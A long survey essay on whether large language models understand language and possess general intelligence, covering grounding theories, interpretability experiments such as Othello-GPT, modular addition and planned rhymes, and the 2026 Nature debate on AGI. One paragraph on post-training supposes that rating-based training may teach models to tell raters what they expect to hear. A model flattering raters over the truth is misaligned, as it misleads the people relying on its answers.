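Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a third approach, which starts from the possibility of error. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at flies, and bees sometimes cause the same state. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and the frog can never be wrong. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we need to know what the state is for. Frogs evolved to have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, just as the heart's function is to pump blood.

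On this account an internal state of an LLM is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing, directly or indirectly.
- It has the function of carrying that information, because a process of selection favoured it for doing so.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it deal with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a system needs senses or a body to meet this condition.

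The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects internal states for predicting text, and what people write is often a poor guide to what is true. People mention black sheep out of proportion to their numbers, because they rarely bother to say that a sheep is white. Michael describes an experiment in which BERT's top two suggestions for the blank in "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". A state that helps with predictions of this sort has the function of tracking what people write about robins rather than robins themselves.

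Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to post-training. When developers train a model on human ratings and the raters prefer accurate answers, the training strengthens the internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states may then have acquired the function of carrying information about the world. If so, two models with the same knowledge could differ in whether their states are about anything, because only one was trained for accuracy.

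One objection is that raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. If most raters think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that agrees with them gets better ratings than one that corrects them, so training might teach models to tell raters what they expect to hear. The objection applies least to training in which something other than a person's opinion determines the reward. Developers now also train models on programs that have to run and on mathematical answers that software can check, where matching the raters' false beliefs doesn't help. But such training covers programs and mathematics much better than it covers facts about birds or battles.

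A version of the same objection applies to evolution. Natural selection favored frogs for leaving more offspring, not for representing the world accurately, and a frog that sometimes snaps at bees may still reproduce well. If this indirect selection can give a frog's internal states the function of tracking flies, selection by fallible raters might give an LLM's states the function of tracking facts. Of the three replies, only this one would mean that an LLM's internal states are about things in their own right, and it depends on a theory of function that many philosophers reject.

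### Do models only borrow our grounding?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that LLMs get around the grounding problem without solving it. They use the mathematics of relations to compare two routes from a person's question to an answer. On the human route, the person consults reliable writings and interprets them, which gives a set of statements that the person could justifiably accept. On the other route, the person types a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets that. For a person in situation *h*, the model's answer is sound if

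P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

This means that the person could also have got every statement the model gives them from the reliable writings. Any other statement counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, because the available evidence doesn't support it. The formula also explains why vague prompts are risky. If a user asks how many people live in Paris and might mean Paris, Texas, an answer is sound only if it is correct for both cities.

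People can also look at snow to find out what colour it is, whereas a model, on this account, can only process what people have already written about snow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience, and that hallucinations are intrinsic to this kind of system, so engineers could not remove them.

Their diagram makes the difference between the routes clear, but the conclusion comes from their leaving out any arrow from the world to the model. A model that reads a thermometer through its harness and reports that the room is at 19 degrees hasn't taken the figure from anyone's writing. The definition of success also makes human sources the standard for everything, so a model that measured something new would, strictly, be hallucinating unless we count the measurement among the reliable writings.

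People also borrow grounding. Almost everyone who talks about electrons relies on physicists to connect the word to the particles. Floridi and colleagues could answer that people ground at least some of their words themselves and build the rest on those, as Harnad proposed. That is a real difference from a text-only LLM, whose grounding is all second-hand, but second-hand grounding could still count as grounding.

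### Meaning as social practice

Most of these accounts explain meaning as a link between a word and a thing. In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein thought this was usually a mistake, and that we should explain a word's meaning by describing how people use it in their activities together. In one example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. In his view, once we know how the two of them use the word, there is nothing more to know about its meaning.

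On a simple reading of Wittgenstein, a word's meaning is its use, and an LLM agent does rather well by that standard. When someone writes "run the tests", the agent runs them. Others read him more strictly. Durt, for example, stresses that "use" covers much more than which words occur together in text. It also includes the behaviour and shared situations that even a baby understands before it can speak.

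Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, sets an even stricter condition, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A speaker who asserts something makes a commitment. Other people can then ask for reasons, point out conflicts with earlier commitments, and stop trusting a speaker who can't defend the claim. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with an LLM, only the human does any of this. The person decides whether an output is correct and answers for the consequences, and the output counts as a reason or a promise only if people treat it as one. For example, if an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund, the passenger will hold the airline, not the chatbot, to the promise.

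According to Fenoglio, this would be true of any model, however capable, because taking part in the practice depends on one's position in it, not on one's abilities. No behaviour could therefore show that a model had begun to take part. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

This is a plausible account of responsibility but a doubtful account of meaning, because people can understand and mean things without having social standing. A six-year-old can't be held to a contract but may understand quite well what "I'll give it back tomorrow" means. A prisoner whose word counts for nothing in court still means something by it. Fenoglio could reply that the child is answerable to parents and friends, while an LLM is not. But if standing is what machines lack, then it is up to people whether machines have it. A society could remove that obstacle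 without changing anything inside the machine, unlike the obstacle that Harnad or Bender and Koller described.

### What senses and a body would add

Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained only on text. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* objects that the argument no longer applies to any leading model, because developers have trained these models on images, sound or video paired with text since GPT-4 in 2023. Durt answers that a video file is just more text to the model. This is true in the sense that the network receives tokens either way, but the tokens have different causes. The word "apple" appears in a text because a writer chose it, while the pattern in a photograph depends on light from a particular apple.

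Images also settle some questions that text can't. The mirror world has the same books as ours but different photographs. A model trained on our pictures with captions such as "the mug on the left" would learn to apply "left" to one side of the picture, and a model trained on the mirror world's pictures would apply it to the other. A model that can pick out the zebra in a photograph also has some of the ability Harnad wanted, although current models still make mistakes about pictures that people find easy.

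Experiments on sensory words suggest that text carries more information about the senses than the octopus story implies. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other stimuli were. The models received only written descriptions, such as a code for a colour. Their ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel, on which violet is close to red though they lie at opposite ends of the spectrum. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but this didn't consistently make it better at rating colours.

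Xu and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They had models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with two earlier surveys, of 829 and about 3,500 people. Some questions were about qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. Others were about how strongly people experience it through each sense, or which parts of the body they use to deal with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the first kind of question, less close on the senses and furthest away on bodily action. Models also trained on images came closer to people's visual ratings.

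The two studies disagree about how much pictures help, but they used different tasks. Comparing two colour codes may need only facts that are common in print, whereas people rarely write down which muscles they use to open a jar. Neither study can show whether a model means anything by "red" or "jar", because a model could give the same ratings as people by learning what people tend to say. They do show that text is a poor substitute for some kinds of experience, most of all the experience of acting, which a camera alone would not supply.

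A body would let a system test its words against what happens. If a robot wrongly judges a jar to be empty, lifting the jar reveals the mistake without a human rater. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training a robot on its success at lifting things could give its internal states functions that concern jars rather than people's opinions about jars. If meaning does require this kind of contact, the requirement rules out text-only models but not machines in general, since engineers can connect a model to cameras, touch sensors and motors.

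## What has been found inside the models

Model-based understanding depends on what happens inside a network, which researchers can examine directly. They can record every number a network computes while it processes a sentence, change some of them, and let the rest of the computation continue. Neuroscientists cannot study a living brain this thoroughly. The hard part is finding out what the numbers represent, if anything. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

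### Three tests on singular and plural

A network that continues "The author that the teachers admire" with "is" rather than "are" presumably keeps some record that "author" is singular. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain how to check:

1. Researchers can read the number (singular or plural) from the network's internal activity.
2. If they change that activity, the verb changes to match.
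3. When the network picks the wrong verb, the internal value is wrong too, and correcting it corrects the verb.

To read the number, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that receives the network's internal vectors and learns to sort them into singular and plural. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a vector **x** by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and goes by the sign of the total:

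**w** · **x** + *b*

A positive total might mean plural and a negative one singular. If the probe is right about sentences it didn't train on, the vectors contain the information.

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that Pythia-70M, a very small model, marks plural nouns in several ways, not all of which affect its verbs. After a probe succeeds, researchers therefore still need to change the information it found and see whether the model's output changes.

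Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT, which can fill in a missing word in a sentence. Each of BERT's internal vectors has 768 numbers. Hao and Linzen found eight directions in this space that together separate singular subjects from plural ones. If a vector **h** has coordinates λ₁ to λ₈ along those directions, **b**₁ to **b**₈, they replaced it with

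**h** − α(λ₁**b**₁ + … + λ₈**b**₈)

Setting α to 1 erases grammatical number, setting it to 2 reverses it, and higher values reverse it more strongly. BERT originally chose the right verb 91.7 per cent of the time. After a strong reversal (α = 5) in one of its middle layers, it chose the wrong verb 84.6 per cent of the time. If the change had only destroyed the information, BERT would have chosen correctly about half the time. BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs remained as good as before, whereas the same change along eight random directions made them much worse, so the eight directions that were chosen for number seem to encode little else.

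Errors fit the pattern too. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an older type of network that processes one word at a time. Probes on its upper layer identified the subject's number correctly about 90 per cent of the time when the network went on to choose the right verb, but only 62 per cent of the time when it went on to choose the wrong one. The problem often began at the subject itself, before any distracting noun appeared. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity just after the subject, it chose the right verb much more often.

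Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing a model's internal signs of a plural noun makes it produce singular verbs, but removing the signs of a singular noun has less effect. Pythia-70M and two larger models seem to mark plural nouns and treat any unmarked noun as singular, much as English adds an "s" only to the plural.

Grammatical number is a very clear example of a representation, but it is a property of words, and a model of the world has to track the things words describe.

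### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists ("E3, D3, C5" and so on). They gave it no rules and no picture of a board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the moves it predicted were almost always legal. Li's team had kept games with one opening, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data. The predictions were almost always legal even in those games, so the network could not have been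 repeating games it had memorised.

Li's team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly. More complicated probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but this left room for doubt, because a powerful enough probe might compute the board state itself from scattered clues. Neel Nanda and his colleagues removed most of that doubt. They guessed that the network might record each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" read the whole board almost perfectly.

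Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. When they changed a disc from black to white, or erased one, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to many games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. Someone finds two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out in a grid like the current position. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, so few people would still say that it was just repeating sounds.

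When Li's team trained the network on random legal games, its choice of a move depended mainly on the squares that made the move legal. When they trained it on championship games, its choice also depended on distant squares, as a good player's does.

Othello-GPT has a world model in the modest sense that it relies on an internal structure that mirrors relations in some domain. It learned this structure by predicting the next item in a list, which is a counterexample to the claim that such training can only teach a network which items tend to follow which.

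### One map or many local rules?

Later studies found that Othello-GPT works out the board using what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules. One rule updates particular squares only when a disc goes on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late on, such as those at the edge. Nanda's team also found that the network relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, and suspected that simple rules are good enough once few squares are left.

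The earlier experiments still hold. They showed that the network has a board state and acts on it, and the later ones are about how it calculates that state. Hundreds of local rules can add up to the right board, but nothing ensures that they are consistent, so they may produce an impossible board in a position where they conflict.

Harvard's *Does AI understand?* reports that Keyon Vafa, who tests AI systems for world models, and his colleagues found such a disagreement in a model they trained on street directions in Manhattan. The model gave accurate directions 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers tried to draw the map that its routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal streets cutting through the grid. Vafa says that the model in effect rebuilds the map at every turn, so the map changes depending on whether the route goes left or right.

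People's mental maps of cities are also full of mistakes, and many New Yorkers would draw a poor map of Manhattan. But a person who notices that two of their beliefs put the same street in different places can tell that something is wrong. A coherent map is also most useful when conditions change, because a driver can use it to work out a detour if the police close a street. Habits about which way to turn may not cover that situation.

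The Manhattan model's 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary routes is poor evidence that it has a coherent map, so we should be careful about inferring a world model from good answers. But the results for this model and Othello-GPT are weaker evidence about chatbots, because one learned only from directions and the other only from Othello. Vafa notes that general LLMs can give the order in which to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, a question they have presumably never encountered. He thinks their world models are still lacking, but also that researchers need better ways to measure them.

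### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding, according to what a model connects. At the level of concepts, it connects the many ways one thing can appear. At the level of states of the world, it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does. At the level of principles, it connects many facts through a rule that produces them all.

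#### The Golden Gate Bridge

Solinsky and Pakhomov take their example of a concept from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Single units in a neural network are often hard to interpret. They note that a unit in one image-recognition network responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, so they store each concept as a direction across many units, and the directions overlap.

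To separate them, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of millions. Researchers call these entries features and work out what each one stands for from the inputs that activate it.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it (as "the colored bridge in SF", for example), mentioned it in another language or showed it in a photograph. The feature reached its highest values only when the input involved that bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude, asked about its physical form, said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model says, but such an extreme intervention provides less evidence about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

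More recent work has found other features that don't depend on a particular language. In 2025 researchers found an "eye" feature that responds to eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to the lines of code that draw the eyes in a picture. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that a feature for producing plural verbs in Pythia-70M favours "are" and "have" as well as Portuguese "são", French "sont" and Italian "hanno". The items in each group share their grammar or their meaning but look nothing alike, so a network that dealt only in strings of characters would have no reason to group them together.

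However, sparse autoencoders can mislead researchers. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the autoencoders sometimes pick up statistical accidents, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their own split single features into several. Researchers' labels for features are guesses until interventions support them.

#### Addition on a wheel

As their example for principles, Beckmann and Queloz use a tiny network that Nanda and another group of colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126. The researchers trained the network on some of the possible sums and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training example right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other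 sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

The researchers worked out how it was getting them right. The network treats each number as a rotation of a wheel, and adds two numbers by adding their rotations, using formulas from school trigonometry such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *k* sets how fast the wheel turns. The right answer gets the highest score, 1. The wrapping around needs no separate step, because a full turn brings a wheel back to where it started.

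One slow wheel isn't precise enough, since the right answer's neighbours score almost as well. A fast wheel separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some numbers further away. The network therefore adds up the scores from five wheels. Two are enough to show why this helps, as in this example for 55 + 71:

| Candidate answer | Slow wheel (*k* = 1) | Fast wheel (*k* = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
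| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Nanda's team disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the wheels had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The jump in accuracy came later, as the memorised answers disappeared. Training included a penalty for large weights, which favoured replacing a long list of answers with a compact method.

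The network has learned a rule that covers every case, so it does much more than the program that looked up falling times in a table. But its grasp of the rule is narrow, because it can only add modulo 113. Someone who understands addition on a clock can also use it to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days.

#### Several methods at once

Larger models rarely rely on a single, simple method. When a version of Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, or its last two digits, 95. Together they give 95. To say which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model uses one path from words like "plays" to sports in general and another from his name to basketball.

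Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general methods like the wheels. They compare an LLM's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Sometimes the wrong mechanism determines the output. For example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but a model may still reject a valid argument about apples being "institutions" because the premises are absurd.

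People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we can trust people's understanding more because people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. The difference is smaller for a model that writes out its steps and has software check its proof, since the check can expose a shortcut that gave a wrong result. Still, a model may use a general method for one sum and a memorised answer for the next, and only looking inside will show which. The question of whether it understands addition may therefore have no single answer.

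### Hidden steps and planning ahead

A model that has facts about Dallas and Texas might still be unable to combine them without writing out the steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku combined facts internally. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the whole answer, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

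Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas were active before it answered, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When they suppressed these features and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer. The model also seems to have such a link, which operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

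The same researchers studied how the model writes rhymes and found that it chose the last word of a line in advance. They had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the likely last word changed. The intervention worked only at the line break, so the ending had been chosen there.

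This is a serious problem for the argument that a system which outputs one word at a time can't look further ahead than the next word. It doesn't prove that models always plan, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also relies on a simplified copy of the model, though they then tested their findings on the original.

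In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for everything that a model is ready to talk about but hasn't said. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal states tend to make the model use that word now or later. They could then list the words that the model was closest to saying at any moment. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the reply.

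These unspoken words mattered for reasoning. With this part of its activity suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Critics of LLMs have long distinguished fluency from thought. This experiment suggests that the two are partly separate inside a single model, which supports the critics' distinction but not their conclusion that LLMs are merely fluent.

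The tool itself is less well established. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with an older tool on two small models, and the older tool did better in every layer of one model and in 22 of 23 layers of the other. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the comparison didn't repeat the experiments on reasoning, so it mainly casts doubt on how widely the tool works. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* also notes that the tool can show which concepts are present but not how the network computes them.

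### Looking for beliefs

Having a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is different from believing that it is in San Francisco. If LLMs have beliefs, something inside them might separate the statements they take to be true from those they take to be false. Several teams trained probes to find it, and the probes seemed to work well at first.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on negated statements. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Scores below chance suggest a systematic error, which a probe would make if it had learned to recognise things that people commonly connect, such as Paris and France, instead of truth. It would correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but it would also label "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

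In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate, meaning that it generally tracks the truth, and coherent, so that the model doesn't accept both a statement and its negation. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, from history to arithmetic. The model should also use the state, so that changing it changes the model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that existing methods didn't meet this standard.

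Later work has had more success with narrower targets. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies from 2025 that found features for how confident a model is in what it knows about a person or in its answer to a question. Gurnee and colleagues used their tool for unspoken words to see Claude register a bug in a program it was only reading. These look like assessments of particular matters, and they are evidence that a model can register that something is wrong without saying so. A general mark of truth would have to do much more, including handle negated statements.

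The absence of a general mark of belief may not mean that models have no beliefs, since nobody has found such a mark in the human brain either. But LLMs may also give opposite answers to the same question when it is rephrased, which is a separate reason for doubt. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think that LLMs represent the world, but they regard this instability as a problem for saying that LLMs have beliefs.

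### What depends on a theory of representation

On this evidence, Othello-GPT has model-based understanding of Othello, the network with the wheels has it for one kind of addition, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has at least a fragment of it for American states and their capitals. In each case, researchers either changed the internal structure and saw the answers change accordingly, or traced exactly how that structure produced the answers.

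Nobody has shown that an LLM has one coherent model of the world, and the Manhattan experiment is a reason not to assume it. Millière and Buckner also describe a stricter standard, which requires a system to use its model to simulate possible futures before it acts. They report no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates sequences of moves in this way. A model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line comes closer, but it is planning text, and it can do that without simulating the events the line describes.

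Whether any of these structures is *about* the world is partly a philosophical question. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On those theories, a successful probe is nearly enough to show that a model represents something in the world. But a climate model contains information about jet streams even if no part of it stands for them, and few people would say that it understands them. Other theories also require the system to use the information, and the editing experiments are evidence that language models do.

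Philosophers disagree about whether representation also requires the possibility of error. Jacqueline Harding thinks it does, because she wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for identifying beliefs. Those who require it usually explain error as a state's failure to perform its function, as when a frog snaps at a bee. Researchers can't tell from a network's activity alone what training selected a state to do.

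If researchers edit Othello-GPT so that the disc on D4 changes colour, and the predicted move changes too, we could say that the network now represents a different disc on D4 or a different set of permitted ways to continue the list of moves. Any edit that changes one will generally change the other, so we can't determine which description is right by running more experiments of this kind. The choice may hardly matter for Othello, because the rules about permitted moves make up most of the game, but it matters a good deal for Manhattan, where the streets exist whether or not anyone writes directions.

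Someone who denies that an LLM's words mean anything can therefore accept all these experiments and say that the structures inside the models are only about text. But this person would have to admit that a structure about text can track the state of a game board, add numbers, and work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying that state as Texas.

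## General intelligence: has it been reached?

An LLM might understand a great deal of language and still lack general intelligence, just as a person can read well but be bad at planning or at learning a new game. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that current LLMs have human-level general intelligence. Critics soon replied that the four had confused good test results with intelligence. The dispute is partly about what the models can do and partly about the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition.

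### Definitions and verdicts

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it with this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which answers each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward.
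- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent can score well only if it does well in many environments that nobody prepared it for, so it has to learn as it goes. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The formula also includes no threshold above which intelligence counts as general.

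In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they took ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and speed, and gave each one 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 just under 60. Both scored zero for long-term storage of new memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a very long prompt as a substitute. A model that can't store new memories therefore can't score above 90 per cent on their scale.

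Companies tend to define AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a narrower standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, but points out that most jobs involve much more than using a computer.

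ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that knows a lot but learns slowly isn't generally intelligent.

| Definition of AGI | Have current systems reached it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can say | Nobody can calculate the score, and no score marks the threshold |
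| A well-educated adult's level in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Models don't store new memories in their weights |
| Better than people at most valuable work (OpenAI) | Not on present evidence | Models do many tasks well, but whole jobs are harder |
| As good as most experts at most computer tasks (Mollick) | Almost | They still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | In one family of games | Nobody has tested "any skill" |
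| The breadth and depth of an individual person (the *Nature* argument) | Yes, according to its defenders | LLMs do well in more fields than most people |

### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work at UC San Diego in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments with Jones.) They argue by inference to the best explanation:

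1. People are the standard example of general intelligence. We recognise it in them by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. No individual is free of error, good at everything or able to make revolutionary discoveries at will, so general intelligence can't require any of this.
3. Current LLMs do things that we would accept as ample evidence of general intelligence in a person.
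4. The best explanation is that they have it too.

The group sorts the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The first, the level of the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman performance, meaning revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The group held that LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

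Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the group's answers to several objections. LLMs seldom act until someone prompts them, but the Oracle of Delphi also answered only when people consulted it. They lack bodies, but so would an intelligent brain in a vat. They state falsehoods confidently, but so do people, who also have false memories. They need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took a year. The group also holds that a system has a world model if it can answer what-if questions correctly.

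The chess comparison works if general intelligence means what a system can do now, but it fails on ARC Prize's definition, which is based on how quickly a system learns. The answer about world models equates having one with making correct predictions, so it can't distinguish a system with one coherent map from one with many local rules that happen to give the same answers.

Two readers of Daily Nous raised other objections. Will Conner argued that the Oracle doesn't settle the question, because it lacked general intelligence if that includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. Daniel Story pointed out that the group defines AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses tasks involving movement as an "anthropocentric bias". The group could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, but that reply is weakened by how much work the brain does when someone catches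 a ball or threads a needle.

The blog post *Turing cycles* goes further and criticizes the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so a system may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This seems right and fits the table above, but the question is still meaningful because we can find out which abilities human-level intelligence includes.

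### Are people and LLMs two equal black boxes?

The *Nature* argument treats a person and an LLM alike, as systems that we judge by their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to the same journal, Vannacci (2026) objects that only the person is a black box. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, but engineers built LLMs and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

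But this is the redescription fallacy again, because a training objective doesn't explain how the finished network gets a new sum right. Researchers could explain that for modular addition only after they looked inside the network and found the rotating wheels. The proposed standard would also deny that people are intelligent if neuroscientists one day traced every step from the sound of a question to the spoken answer. A known mechanism would then fully account for human conversation, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

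The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, makes a better case for treating people and LLMs differently. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, developers train LLMs on human writing, so a good essay from an LLM is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same essay from a student with no access to a phone. Maudlin concludes that outputs alone can never show intelligence, because a huge look-up table could produce the same outputs.

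He is right that we should use everything we know about how a system came about. The look-up table is less of a worry, for the reasons that apply to Blockhead. Because an LLM learned from human text, we should give it less credit for whatever it could have copied or adapted from that text, and reduce the credit least for answers that no human had found.

### The reply, point by point

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, co-wrote a reply to the *Nature* article with two colleagues. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus), makes six main points.

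**The definition has changed.** AGI used to mean robust, flexible competence across many environments, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as well as Hendrycks for this definition. They say that others have since weakened the term to mean high test scores or economic usefulness. Their complaint about the history is fair, and Hendrycks and colleagues did find that GPT-5 fell well short. But Legg and Hutter's formula fits their argument poorly, because it scores an agent only on how much reward it collects, regardless of how the agent works inside.

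**Good scores can mislead.** Developers can train models on a test or on material very like it. In 2014 some judges took Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, for a human. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, such as a scan, so those answers can't have depended on it. The Goostman example is weaker now that LLMs have passed a harder, three-party test, but the medical one illustrates a real problem with judging a model by its score.

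**The economic effects are small.** The reply cites studies that found models could reliably do only a small part of most occupations, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. The studies of occupations are old, dating from 2023. Productivity is an indirect measure of intelligence, because it also depends on whether firms use AI and how quickly they reorganise themselves.

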